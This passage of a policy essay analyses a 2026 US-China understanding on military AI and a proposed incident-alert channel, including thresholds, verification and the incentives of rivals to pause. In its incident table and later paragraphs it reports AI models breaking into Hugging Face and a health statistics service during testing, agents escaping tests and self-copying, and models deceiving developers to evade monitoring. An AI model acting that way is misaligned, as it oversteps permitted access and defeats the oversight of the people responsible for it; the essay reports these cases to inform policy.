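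Bessent gave the most concrete account. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the two sides have ruled out launching any major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than the agreement Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the rule governs how militaries use AI, so testing a model cannot verify compliance.

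By 5 December, neither government had published a threshold for an alert or reported a separate session of the AI dialogue. The hour in Shenzhen may have been the promised exchange, but the results officials have described don't include shared testing methods.

### The Global Call's deadline

Governments have no international agreement on red lines and are very unlikely to reach one before the Global Call's deadline, which is less than four weeks away. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but Reuters lists import duties and the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

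The campaign can point to some progress, since a year ago the two governments had neither a military understanding nor an incident channel. The understanding Bessent described resembles the campaign organisers' example of keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and the channel could eventually carry warnings about dangerous models. However, the Global Call's red lines were meant to be clear, verifiable and enforced. The understanding meets none of these conditions, as it is unpublished and only one side has described it in detail.

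### What would count as an incident?

Alerts between governments need a threshold, just as suspensions do. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that a British research group recorded 306 cases of AI systems slipping out of control in July 2026. If each government reported every such case, the channel would carry about ten alerts a day, and officials would soon stop reading them.

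According to the same commentary, the main dispute is over who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. If each government decides for itself, both can stay silent about anything embarrassing. If Washington writes the definition for both, China will regard the channel as an American instrument.

Some recent cases show how awkward the choice is.

| Incident | Beijing line involved | Should the other government hear about it? |
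|---|---|---|
| A US military analyst's chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran | None | Yes, urgently |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing | Cyberattacks, on a broad reading | Probably, since Chinese developers publish models there |
| An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service | Cyberattacks, weakly | Australia needed to know, and China hardly did |
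| Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used AI for espionage | Cyberattacks, on a broad reading | An alert would amount to an accusation |

Huxiu takes the first case from a CNN report and adds that American forces had begun an operation to board the ship before a senior analyst stopped it. Neither government has confirmed the story or linked it to the channel. If the story is accurate, one of the most dangerous AI incidents between the two countries happened because a model was wrong and people believed it. That crosses none of the five red lines, so an alert system limited to them would have missed it.

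In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about the opposite mistake, that one country could take a technical accident for an attack if there are no shared criteria for an alert and no common idea of how to respond. An agent that escapes from an American test and breaks into a Chinese bank would look much like an American hacking operation, at least for the first few hours. A prompt warning would be most valuable during those hours, when it would also be hardest to believe.

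The two governments could build on reporting rules that already exist in both countries. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This is close to the Beijing line on deception. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, put an incident in the most serious class if it causes direct losses of 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. A joint definition could combine California's type of event with China's loss threshold.

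Test results could trigger alerts too. One government might warn the other when a model crosses a red line in the laboratory, before it has harmed anyone, but the warning would show a rival how capable the model is. A warning limited to the red line involved and the safeguards already in place would reveal less, though it would still give the rival some information about the model.

### Would rivals agree?

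The best argument that China and the United States would both adopt the criteria is that each can suffer from the other's accidents. A self-copying agent from Shanghai could reach servers in Ohio, and an American open-weight model could help a terrorist in Guangdong. Analysts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see room to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

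Incident reporting is a sensible place to start because neither side has to give up a model and officials get practice at agreeing on a threshold. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability in the relationship outlast the two leaders' friendship.

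Both governments have reasons to resist a red line with consequences, because it could make a country lose its lead and each blames the other for the danger. While praising the agreement with Xi, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers. Chan also expects distrust to slow even modest cooperation.

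Chinese officials have their own reasons for caution. A common test would require access to models and computers that they consider strategic, and Dong Ting has argued that American standards also serve as industrial policy. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, says in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade is easier to advance than AI, and that early results on farm trade might build trust. Starting there may be good diplomacy, but AI capabilities are improving faster than the two countries are working through the issues between them.

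The fear of being bound alone is probably the hardest obstacle, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a government expects a dangerous model to cost its own country $20 billion if it goes ahead. Pausing would avoid that, but would cost $100 billion in lost advantage if the rival carried on. If both paused, neither would lose ground. With *q* as the chance that the rival also pauses, pausing is worthwhile only if

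20 > 100 × (1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be above 80%. Few officials in either capital would put the other side's reliability that high today.

The two governments can improve these odds by using tests that both can check and by choosing milder consequences. Such tests raise *q*, because each side would see whether the other had paused. Milder consequences reduce the $100 billion. An alert costs very little, and requiring further testing at a yellow line causes a delay of weeks, so both could be acceptable with much less trust. The two governments could plausibly adopt these first, perhaps starting with cyberattacks, and leave suspension until they have compared several verdicts.

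They could also make the obligations conditional, with each country's suspension rule taking effect only once the other's does. Neither country would then have to fear being bound alone, but the rules may never take effect. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions likewise takes effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it. China and the United States signed it in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it is still not in force.
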